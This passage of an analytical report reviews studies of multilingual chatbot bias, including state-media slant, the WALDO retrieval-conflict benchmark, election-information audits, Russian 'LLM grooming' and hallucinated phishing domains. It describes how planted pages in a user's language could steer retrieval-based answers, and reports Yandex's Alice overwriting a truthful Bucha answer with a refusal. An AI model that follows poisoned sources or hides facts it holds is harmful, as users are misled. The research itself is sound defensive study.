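|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

Switching from English to Chinese raised the balance on China issues by 17 to 43 points. On US issues, it raised the balance by 5 to 7 points for the two American models and lowered it by 8 to 10 for the two Chinese ones. A general tendency to be more positive in Chinese can therefore explain only a small part of the shift on China issues. The US issues are an imperfect control, because Lim and Röttger took them from Chinese news and some are really about China, such as the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the US.

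The language of the prompt affected stance slightly more than the country where the model was developed did. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the prompting language moved a model's neutral point about three times as much as the choice of model did. The shift varied by topic, so a developer could not remove it with one fixed correction for each language.

GPT-3.5 and the other models in the original audits are well out of date. *Model Audit*, on the project's website, uses a panel of AI judges to assess nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The researchers left out questions that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly a quarter of the prompts, so its result may not reflect how it handles the most sensitive ones.

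DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese and English answers on China differed fairly little, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of comparisons. This does not make the model more neutral, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, describing the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* also compared models within each language and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. A test that only compares a model's answers across languages will miss a slant that appears in all of them.

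### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the sixth study looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language, such as Hungarian, Turkmen or Icelandic. This makes it possible to link the language to a government. Waight and colleagues put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the local language, and an AI judge chose which of the two answers was more favourable to the country. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, in which a low score means little press freedom.

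The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In countries with the freest press, local-language answers were about as favourable as English ones, or slightly less so. Waight and colleagues suggest that a competitive press produces more negative news, so the pattern may reflect criticism in free countries as well as praise in unfree ones.

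Messing, a co-author who built the website, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language for newer models. Countries with less press freedom therefore get more favourable answers fairly consistently, but the shift in tone could still be small. The calculation excludes refusals, which *Cross-National Audit* found ranged from 2.5% of prompts for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

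The cross-country result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth, in the amount of text online and in how well models handle their languages. Two checks make some of these explanations less likely. The pattern held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and it did not appear when the researchers asked about the US or China in the same 37 languages. Censorship could still produce the pattern without any planted text, by removing criticism from the web. That would also be an effect of state control, but filtering propaganda out of the training data would not fix it.

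All six studies concern exposure to government text or favourable tone, and none measures whether the answers are false. "China is a democracy" is a contested political claim, while a false report that a polling station has closed is an error that can stop someone from voting. Some evidence of false answers comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Governments wrote this text to persuade human readers, and the models were trained on it along with everything else. Under the definition used here, that is not yet manipulation through a chatbot, but it gives governments a reason to attempt it.

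They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, consistently uses the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other training text and few speakers elsewhere. Persian does not fit the last condition well, because exiles and foreign broadcasters also publish a lot in it. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* (2026), an audit with the fact-checking group Factnameh, asked seven models about Iranian politics, mostly in Persian and with web search available. Only 88 of 1,152 answers (7.6%) sided with the Iranian government, and 63 of those 88 answered questions worded in the government's own terms.

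This is consistent with the cross-country study, because an answer can be more favourable in one language than in another and still be critical in both. Only the Persian audit scored the answers on an absolute scale. Its results show that low press freedom at home need not lead to pro-government answers when other sources exist in the language. The audit also found that Gemini ran its own search for 21% of the Persian prompts, compared with 54% of the same prompts in English, so it answered most of the Persian prompts from its training alone.

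### Two documents and one question

When a chatbot searches the web, it may find that pages in different languages disagree. Ordinary searches make it hard to study which pages the chatbot follows. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) points out that correct evidence often exists mainly in English, so an apparent preference for English pages may be a preference for pages with the answer.

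Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, avoided this problem by controlling what the model reads. For their benchmark, WALDO, they collected facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia since 2020 but that were missing from the English article on the same subject. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote questions about each fact in both languages, giving 11,888 pairs. For each model tested, the researchers kept only facts from after its training data ended and questions it got wrong without documents. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the documents.

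One fact concerns Cinnamoroll, a Japanese cartoon character whose official YouTube channel opened on 3 March 2023. The model receives the Japanese article, which gives this date, together with the English article in one of two versions:

- In the missing-fact test, the English article does not mention the date.
- In the conflict test, the English article gives the date as 7 April 2023, which GPT-5.6 Terra has inserted.

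The model then gets the question in Japanese or in English. The documents are the same in both cases, so a systematic difference in the answers must come from the query language.

Ki and colleagues measure that difference as follows, where the source language is the one whose Wikipedia has the original fact:

gap = share of questions answered with the original fact when asked in the source language − the same share when asked in English

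At a gap of 100 percentage points, the model always gives the original fact when asked in the source language and never when asked in English. At a gap of 0, it gives the original fact equally often in both languages on average, although its answers may still be wrong.

When the English article lacked the fact, the five large commercial models showed little or no gap, while three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters showed gaps of 12 to 18 points. When the articles conflicted, all eight models favoured the one in the language of the question, with an average gap of 55.7 points.

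This also held when the documents looked more like search results. For a sample of 100 questions, Ki and colleagues added four pages from a web search, two in each language. These are the shares of questions that each model answered with the original fact:

| Model | Fact missing in English: asked in source language | Fact missing in English: asked in English | Conflict: asked in source language | Conflict: asked in English |
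|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.3% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.2% | 66.5% | 59.3% | 14.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 59.8% | 41.3% | 51.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 84.7% | 61.8% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.2% | 90.6% | 75.5% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.4% | 88.3% | 67.4% | 21.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95.8% | 93.7% | 78.2% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.4% | 95.1% | 84.9% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.5, the model with the most recent training data, was the best at finding a fact that only one article contained. It also had the largest gap when the articles conflicted, at 68.1 points. It could evidently read the Japanese or Bengali article when asked in English, because it did so whenever the English article did not contain the fact.

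Difficulty reading foreign text therefore can't explain the result for the commercial models. When Ki and colleagues put the true fact in both articles, the gap almost disappeared for seven of the eight models. They also found that the open-weight models' preference wasn't explained by the length or order of the documents, by how closely the question's wording resembled each article, or by whether the subject was local to the source language.

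A preference for sources in the user's language is sometimes reasonable. *MLAIRE* (2026) notes that people generally prefer search results in the language of their query, if only because they can read and check them. That is a good reason to choose a Korean page over an English one with the same content, but not to believe the Korean page when the two disagree.

### When the false page is in the user's language

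In the main conflict test, the error is always in the English article. The researchers also tested the reverse case, which matters more for people who use a chatbot in another language. They put the original fact in the English article and the false version in the source-language one. If models simply trusted source-language articles more, they would follow the false version in this test, whatever the query language.

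The input contained the correct answer in both cases, but the models' preference changed with the language of the question. The eight models gave the original fact in 77% of cases on average when asked in English, but in only 23% when asked in the source language, where no model exceeded 29%.

The two tests together suggest that models can use sources in one language to fill gaps in another, but tend to repeat a falsehood planted in the user's own language even when a source in another language is correct. An attacker could exploit this. Suppose a Bengali speaker asks a chatbot in Bengali about a change of polling station, and the only official notice is in English. If no Bengali page mentions the change, a good commercial model will probably find the answer in the English notice. But if a propagandist has published a Bengali page naming the wrong place, the model will probably repeat that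 instead.

That conclusion is an inference, because the researchers created WALDO's conflicts themselves. Both documents were Wikipedia articles and looked equally trustworthy. A planted page might have an unfamiliar address or a recent date that a model could take into account. The facts were also new to the models, and a model that had learned the right answer in training might be less likely to follow a false page.

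Li and colleagues gave models real state media articles about territorial disputes, and the models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they were given. The effect was strongest for English articles aimed at foreign readers, which suggests that a government can influence answers without writing in its own language.

WALDO doesn't show that speakers of low-resource languages face a stronger preference. The gap in answers was not clearly related to how much text a language has. In the three open-weight models, the query language did change the probability of the original answer more in Bengali (28 points under conflict) than in French (13), but Ki and colleagues could not measure this in the commercial models. If the danger is greater in Bengali, the more likely reason is that fewer pages are available. A false French page usually has to compete with accurate French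 ones, while in a data void the planted page may be the only one in the user's language. WALDO did not test how many accurate pages it takes to outweigh one false page in the same language.

### Two ways to reduce the preference

Most proposed remedies change which pages a search returns, or translate the pages before the model reads them. Ki and colleagues instead changed how the model uses the pages it has, which they could do only with the three open-weight models. They used conflict questions on which the models had shown the preference.

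The researchers first tried switching off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They looked for heads that pushed the model towards the source-language answer when the question was in that language, and towards the false English answer when the question was in English. Switching off the eight strongest reduced the gap by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 1 to 2 points for eight random heads. For Llama-3.1, the gap fell from 63.0 to about 56 points. These heads contribute to the preference, but most of it must arise elsewhere.

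The second method, QLoRA, trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. One version rewarded the model for giving the original fact when asked in English. The other also penalised the false answer and rewarded the right one in the source language. The gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | Before | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
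| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 59.0 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The paper describes its best result as a reduction of "up to 61.5%". This is a drop of 61.5 percentage points for Llama-3.1, from 63.0% to 1.5%, which is a relative reduction of about 98%. When asked in English, Llama-3.1 also gave the original fact 84.0% of the time after the second kind of training, up from 15.7%.

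Such a large improvement is suspicious because nothing in the two articles indicates which one is right. In the training data, the true fact was always in the source-language article, so the model could do well just by learning to favour that article over the English one. It might also have learned to recognise sentences that GPT-5.6 Terra had inserted. The researchers repeated the experiment with the roles swapped and again reduced the gap to under 5 points, but this time the true fact was always in the English article. A stricter test would mix the two arrangements, so that the language of an article gave no clue to its accuracy.

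The training also requires the right answer to each question in advance, which a developer can supply for a benchmark but not for future news. Ki and colleagues say that a model should tell the user about the disagreement when it cannot determine which page is right, but neither of their methods trains it to do so.

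## Audits of chatbots on elections and news in several languages

Ki and colleagues wrote the false sentences in their experiment and gave each model both articles. In an audit, researchers ask commercial chatbots questions, usually with web search available, and check the answers against the facts. The chatbot has to choose whether to search and which pages to use. Audits therefore come closer than the experiment did to measuring how often users get a wrong answer that somebody could exploit. The cause of a wrong answer is harder to identify in an audit, since a Spanish answer may differ from an English one because the chatbot searched differently, found different pages or is worse at Spanish.

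### Voting rules in English and Spanish

In October 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and researchers, published a test in which five models, now long out of date, answered questions about voting in Arizona in English and Spanish. More than half of the Spanish answers contained wrong information, compared with 43% of the English ones.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) did a much larger audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, published in September 2026, tested six models with questions about ten US states, in English and Spanish. For each state, the models were asked 15 ordinary questions, such as whether voters need to show ID, and five leading questions that hinted at fraud, such as how many noncitizens vote without getting caught. This produced 2,400 answers,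 400 from each model.

Analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official rules. In English, 71% were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12% in English and 18% in Spanish. The rest were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. These incomplete answers account for about ten points of the 16-point gap between the languages. They can keep someone from voting, but they give an attacker less to exploit than a wrong date or place would.

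These are the shares of accurate and complete answers by model:

| Model | English | Spanish | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Under 64% | Over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language, and a model might answer differently the next time. The standard error gives a rough idea of how large a difference chance alone tends to produce:

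standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + q × (1 − q) ÷ n)

Here p and q are the shares in the two languages and n is the number of answers in each. Chance rarely produces a difference of more than two standard errors. With 900 answers per language, the standard error for all six models together is 2.2 points, so the 16-point gap is about seven standard errors and almost certainly real. Each model has only 150 answers per language. The gaps for DeepSeek and Muse Spark are still about four standard errors, but those for GPT-5.5 and Grok are about 1.8, so either could be due to chance.

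The percentages may not match what voters see. The researchers reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which can lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. They collected Muse Spark's answers by hand from Meta's chatbot. They chose several states because the rules there had recently changed, which makes the questions harder than average.

The Spanish gap may exist because models search less often in Spanish, as Gemini did in Persian in Gazzetta's audit. Among answers to ordinary questions that cited no source, only a third were complete, and among the Spanish ones fewer than one in ten were. For the leading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers cited no source. It is unclear how much of the 16-point gap this explains. Literal translation also caused confusion, such as between polling places and county election offices.

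Other errors appeared in both languages. When asked whether Pennsylvania voters are told about mistakes on their mail ballots, all six models gave answers in at least one language that wrongly included a missing or incorrect date as enough to invalidate a ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Five of the six gave an outdated deadline for correcting a mismatched signature in Arizona. These answers were based on old rules, so better Spanish would not fix them.

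The language gap almost disappeared for the leading questions. Models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. An AI model graded the answers and was 92% to 100% accurate in a check of a small sample, so grading errors could explain the two-point difference. Leading questions are also easier in one respect, because a model can refute a famous claim about voting machines with one well-publicised fact, while a complete answer about mail voting needs several exact rules.

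Fact-checkers have covered most of these claims extensively, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that models may do worse on new or very local ones. Five of the six models failed to refute the claim in a question about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Someone trying to mislead voters would do better with a new rumour about one county than with the claims in this test.

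### Chinese claims in Mandarin and English

NewsGuard's July 2026 audit tested false claims that a government or its supporters had actually spread. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, put ten pro-China claims to 11 chatbots in Mandarin and English. For each claim, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true, which gives 220 answers per language. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the Mandarin answers and 24% of the English ones. (A third type of prompt, written to get round the chatbots' safeguards, is not part of these figures.)

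One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. When asked about it neutrally in English, Mistral's chatbot replied that no credible reports supported the claim. When asked the same question in Mandarin, it said the claim was true and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

By the formula above, the standard error is:

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 220 + 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 220) ≈ 0.043

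The 9-point gap is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the formula treats the 220 answers in each language as independent, when they concern only ten claims with 22 answers each. If the chatbots repeated one claim in all 22 Mandarin answers but only two English ones, that claim alone would produce a gap of 9 points.

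Comparisons between individual chatbots are even weaker, because each gave only 20 answers per language. Lin and Blachez report that Meta's chatbot was 2.5 times as likely to repeat a falsehood in Mandarin as in English, but this reflects five answers (25%) compared with two (10%). DeepSeek's rate was 50% in Mandarin and 30% in English, and Mistral's and Grok's rates were twice as high in Mandarin as in English. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

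The subject appears to have mattered more than the language. Half of the claims were about Taiwan and half about events in the West:

| Subject of the claim | Mandarin | English | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| The West | 25% | 15% | 20% |

The two Mandarin figures average about 32%, slightly below the 33% that NewsGuard gives for all Mandarin answers. Using the lower figure would make the language gap a little smaller. The 15-point difference between subjects is larger than the language gap, but it compares two different sets of five claims, and the claims about Taiwan might have been more believable. The language comparison avoids this problem because it uses the same ten claims in both languages.

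Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets report Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to dominate the results. This fits the high English rate, since there are few good English pages on topics such as a Taiwanese petition. It fits the Mandarin rate less well, because Taiwan has a free press that publishes in Mandarin, mostly in traditional characters. Reliable pages therefore probably existed, and the chatbots probably either missed them or did not follow them.

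This may also explain why using Mandarin made more difference in NewsGuard's test than using Spanish did with ISD's leading questions. Beijing controls much of what people publish in Mandarin, as Waight and colleagues showed, while nobody has comparable control over Spanish reporting on American elections. The citations also fit this explanation, since the Mandarin answers cited the Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times and the English answers cited no Sputnik site.

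NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It took the ten claims from its own database of falsehoods, which it licenses to AI companies, and a high error rate helps to sell that database. This interest is no reason to dismiss the audit, but NewsGuard's staff also chose the claims, wrote the prompts and judged the answers. An earlier NewsGuard test, in January 2025, covered ten false claims in seven languages. The chatbots repeated the claims in just over a quarter of 2,100 responses, according to the German broadcaster DW.

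### News questions in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a BBC-led study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions were about major international stories, such as who the Pope was and how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

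That figure includes problems with sources as well as accuracy, so it is not a rate of falsehoods. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, and problems with sources affected 31%. The prompts asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which added a requirement they could fail to meet. Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published, and 76% of its answers had a significant problem.

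The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) says that assistants did so "regardless of language or territory", but the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster judged only about 120 answers, for a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a range that wide. But the study does not show that language caused the differences. The EBU and BBC state in the full report that they did not design it for such comparisons, and each broadcaster's journalists judged their own set of answers, so some may have been stricter than others. The absence of a clear language pattern is therefore weak evidence that language makes no difference.

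The report found that answers in English were more likely than those in other languages to include at least one link to a source, a difference that can be identified without judgement. English speakers could therefore more often check what they read.

A chatbot that finds little material in the user's language may draw unfounded conclusions or use unreliable sources. When a Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the broadcaster's website and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Asked in Czech why President Zelensky doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot used a site that Czech military intelligence had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. The study can't show how common such cases are in each language.

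### How chatbots compare with search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot usually look somewhere else, so an error rate of 24% or 33% should be compared with that of other sources. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published by the American broadcaster NPR in August 2026, compares chatbots with search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each story, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

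The chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time and left it unchallenged less often than the search engines did. Their advantage is more impressive because a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have lowered the search engines' overall result. The AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines, and Bing's failed to debunk the story in most cases.

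NPR tested only English, where fact-checks of foreign propaganda are easiest to find. Its result is close to NewsGuard's English figure, but the two are not independent, because NewsGuard supplied the stories for both and both include the Taiwanese petition. The comparison with search engines might differ in Mandarin. A chatbot that relies on sources in the user's language would have the same poor pages to choose from as the search engine, but would give the user one confident answer instead of ten links.

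Chatbots can also draw on sources in other languages, an advantage that could matter more in smaller languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he had seen a chatbot find and use a debunking that existed only in Turkish, which an ordinary search in English would probably have missed. Good models did the same in Ki and colleagues' experiment.

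### Deliberate seeding or data voids

Researchers disagree about why Russian propaganda turns up in chatbots' answers. Some blame "LLM grooming", in which propagandists publish in bulk so that models will learn from their pages or find them in a search. Others blame data voids, where a chatbot finds hardly any other pages.

Much of the argument concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on an open model for European languages, describes over 190 sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. The following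 month, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised that audit for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025, they put 13 questions of their own choosing, including five of NewsGuard's, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, always in English. Only 5% of the 416 answers confirmed a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The type of question made a large difference:

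| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the seeding had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda sites in response to all kinds of questions. Because chatbots cited them only for obscure claims, they attribute the citations to data voids and conclude that users are unlikely to meet such material under normal conditions.

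The pattern is real, but it does not rule out seeding. A planted page about NATO competes with thousands of news reports and will rarely reach the top of the results, while one about laboratories in Armenia may have no competition. Mass publishing would therefore produce the same pattern if it worked only where reliable pages were scarce. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but consider it unlikely here because the Pravda network translates everything it can, whether or not other media have covered it. This is evidence about how the network chooses its material, but the network could still have an effect, because a site that publishes on everything will fill some voids without targeting them.

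Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the findings on data voids don't contradict NewsGuard's, and Lawfare, a site on law and national security, says that accidental exposure and deliberate seeding both occur. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. That imbalance can come from propagandists adding questionable sources or from a shortage of journalism.

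Gemini's results in the study by Alyukov and colleagues don't fit either explanation well. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Those answers may have come from its training, from other pages or from a tendency to accept whatever a question assumes. The researchers think the chatbots probably didn't invent their false answers, because several made the same mistakes. But the only wrong answer to these yes-or-no questions was "yes", so chatbots could easily agree by chance.

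A newer study by the British think tank Demos supports the seeding side. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported on it in July 2026 in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The researchers took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. They put these to five models in English, German and French. In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% it rejected the claim in some way.

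The Demos researchers say that the group's pages contain hundreds of technical details that make them more visible to AI systems. If so, somebody deliberately prepared the pages for machines. But the questions came from the group's own articles, and some of the claims, such as that Ukraine uses dead soldiers in meat products, were so bizarre that few other outlets would have mentioned them. The Pravda citations resulted from the same close match between question and page. Some of the models were also small or old. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model Demos tested, which had never been used in the public ChatGPT.

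The right remedy depends on which explanation carries more weight. If a few networks cause most of the trouble, search providers can block their sites, but if the main cause is a shortage of reliable pages, another network can take the place of one that is blocked. These audits provide little evidence about what chatbots learned in training, because citations only show which pages a model found in a search. A chatbot that learned a falsehood from the Pravda network in training could repeat it without citing anything.

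### Russian claims in different languages

If data voids are the main cause, Russian propaganda should appear more often in answers in languages where reliable reporting is scarcer. The available comparisons only partly test this. Another ISD study, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source linked to the Russian state. The share was 15% in French and German and 20% in Spanish and Italian, a difference of three answers out of the 60 in each language. It varied more with the wording of the question, from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two of the cited links led to Pravda sites.

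All five languages have a large free press, so the data void explanation would predict this result. It is a weak test of that explanation, though, because a chatbot can cite a source without repeating its claims.

Larger differences appear when Russian is one of the languages. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), an early audit of chatbots on the war in Ukraine, found weaker performance in Russian. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, asked six chatbots seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, including whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright, though they sometimes presented settled facts as matters of perspective.

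DeepSeek was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation" in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). There is much more text in Russian than in Ukrainian, so a shortage of text can't explain the result. A better explanation is who writes most of the text, as it was for Chinese.

Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the same questions in English. Samokhodskyi filmed Alice writing a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. Alice evidently had access to the information, so the refusal was censorship rather than a gap in its knowledge.

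In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared the open-weight model Gemma 3 with three versions adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. They asked each model to divide 100% of probability between two opposing accounts of issues such as whether Ukrainians are a separate nation. When they asked in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation, and the one adapted for Russian users was the most resistant. The models had no documents to consult, so the difference must come from their training or the form of the prompts. A Ukrainian agency that chose a model for its national origin could therefore get one that is less resistant to Russian disinformation, especially since many Ukrainians also use Russian.

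Propaganda can also reach chatbots through Wikipedia. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), Latvian journalists compared chatbots' answers in Latvian and Russian. When asked in Latvian, the chatbots did not cite propaganda outlets directly, but some of the Wikipedia articles they relied on contained false statements that matched the Kremlin's messages. Banning a list of websites would not filter out these statements, and they may take longer to correct in Wikipedia editions with few active editors.

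These tests mostly leave out the languages in which a data void would be easiest to fill. According to NewsGuard's March 2025 report, as reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the Pravda network publishes in Irish, and about 30 of its 150 sites target countries in Africa, the Pacific and other regions outside Europe. An Irish speaker who asks about laboratories in Armenia may find no page in Irish on the subject other than the network's own. An audit of the same obscure claims in Irish and English would test the data void explanation better than another audit in English alone.

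## Impersonation of banks, companies and news outlets

Gaps in a chatbot's knowledge can also help impersonators. If a chatbot invents a web address for a bank, a criminal can register that address and put a copy of the bank's login page there. A chatbot that searches the web may also recommend a criminal's fake page or phone number because it can't tell the fake from the real one. Security companies have measured how often models invent addresses, but there is little evidence on how often people lose money as a result.

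### Invented web addresses

In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands, using questions an ordinary person might ask after losing a bookmark. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers contained 131 different hostnames (such as login.example.com) on 97 domains (the part that somebody registers, such as example.com). Of the 97 domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

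The widely repeated figure of 34% is 33 of 97 domains. Netcraft also presents it as a share of the hostnames and as the chance that a user gets a wrong address, but it measures neither, because it counts each domain once however often the model gave it. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about one bank, giving the right address 18 times and two different wrong ones once each. Two of the three domains (67%) are wrong, but only 10% of the answers are. If the model kept repeating a single wrong address, the figure would instead understate the share of wrong answers. Netcraft also doesn't say how many of the 28 inactive domains were unregistered. A parked domain already has an owner, so a fraudster can't simply buy it from a registrar.

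Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger study in June 2026. The researchers put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. Security databases already listed 13,229 of them (0.61%) as malicious. Two thirds of those were malware sites. Only 16%, or about one in a thousand of all the addresses collected, were phishing pages, which imitate an organisation to steal passwords or card details.

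These rates don't show what users normally encounter. Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept whatever a question assumes. Some asked for things few customers would want, like the administrators' page of an online marketplace. The researchers also discarded every response in which the model gave no address or said it didn't know, so a model that usually declined would look no better than one that always guessed.

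Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that a fraudster could buy, but this is hard to reconcile with its breakdown of the 809,455 addresses that led nowhere. It describes 89% of them as invented pages or subdomains on existing domains, which a fraudster can't register. The remaining 11%, about 87,600 addresses, can't contain 250,000 different domains. Even the lower number would be a large opportunity for fraudsters.

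Unit 42 ran each prompt at three levels of randomness and compared the two models to find the invented addresses that chatbots would keep repeating. In March 2026, both models produced addresses on the same unregistered domain for a national postal service's online marketplace, even at the lowest level of randomness. Somebody registered that domain 23 days later and used it for a phishing site. In another case, somebody registered the domain after 51 days, and the site offered a malicious Android app in a postal service's name.

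These cases show that models can predict which addresses criminals will use, but not that the criminals got the idea from a chatbot or that a chatbot sent anyone to the sites. Fraudsters can also send links by text message or email, and a person can easily think of the same names, which typically combine a brand with an ordinary word. In the case of a large bank in the United Arab Emirates, a fraudster had registered the address 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. Unit 42 describes six cases but doesn't report how many domains on its list were later registered, or how often similar names that no model produced are registered.

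Programmers download packages of ready-made code by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected such names from five leading models. About 1% of them were registered within six months. The rate was the same whether or not the names were on a list that had accidentally become public, which suggests that few attackers were using the list. However, one invented name became a malicious package after the test, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. Packages are a different target from banks, so the 1% rate can't be applied to web addresses.

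### Small organisations and other languages

Netcraft says that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global companies, but gives no figures for either group. It attributes the difference to how rarely the smaller institutions appear in training data. This is plausible, because Cheang and colleagues found that models mostly invent unconnected answers about the most obscure subjects. But the test covered 50 brands across several industries, so it can't have included many regional banks.

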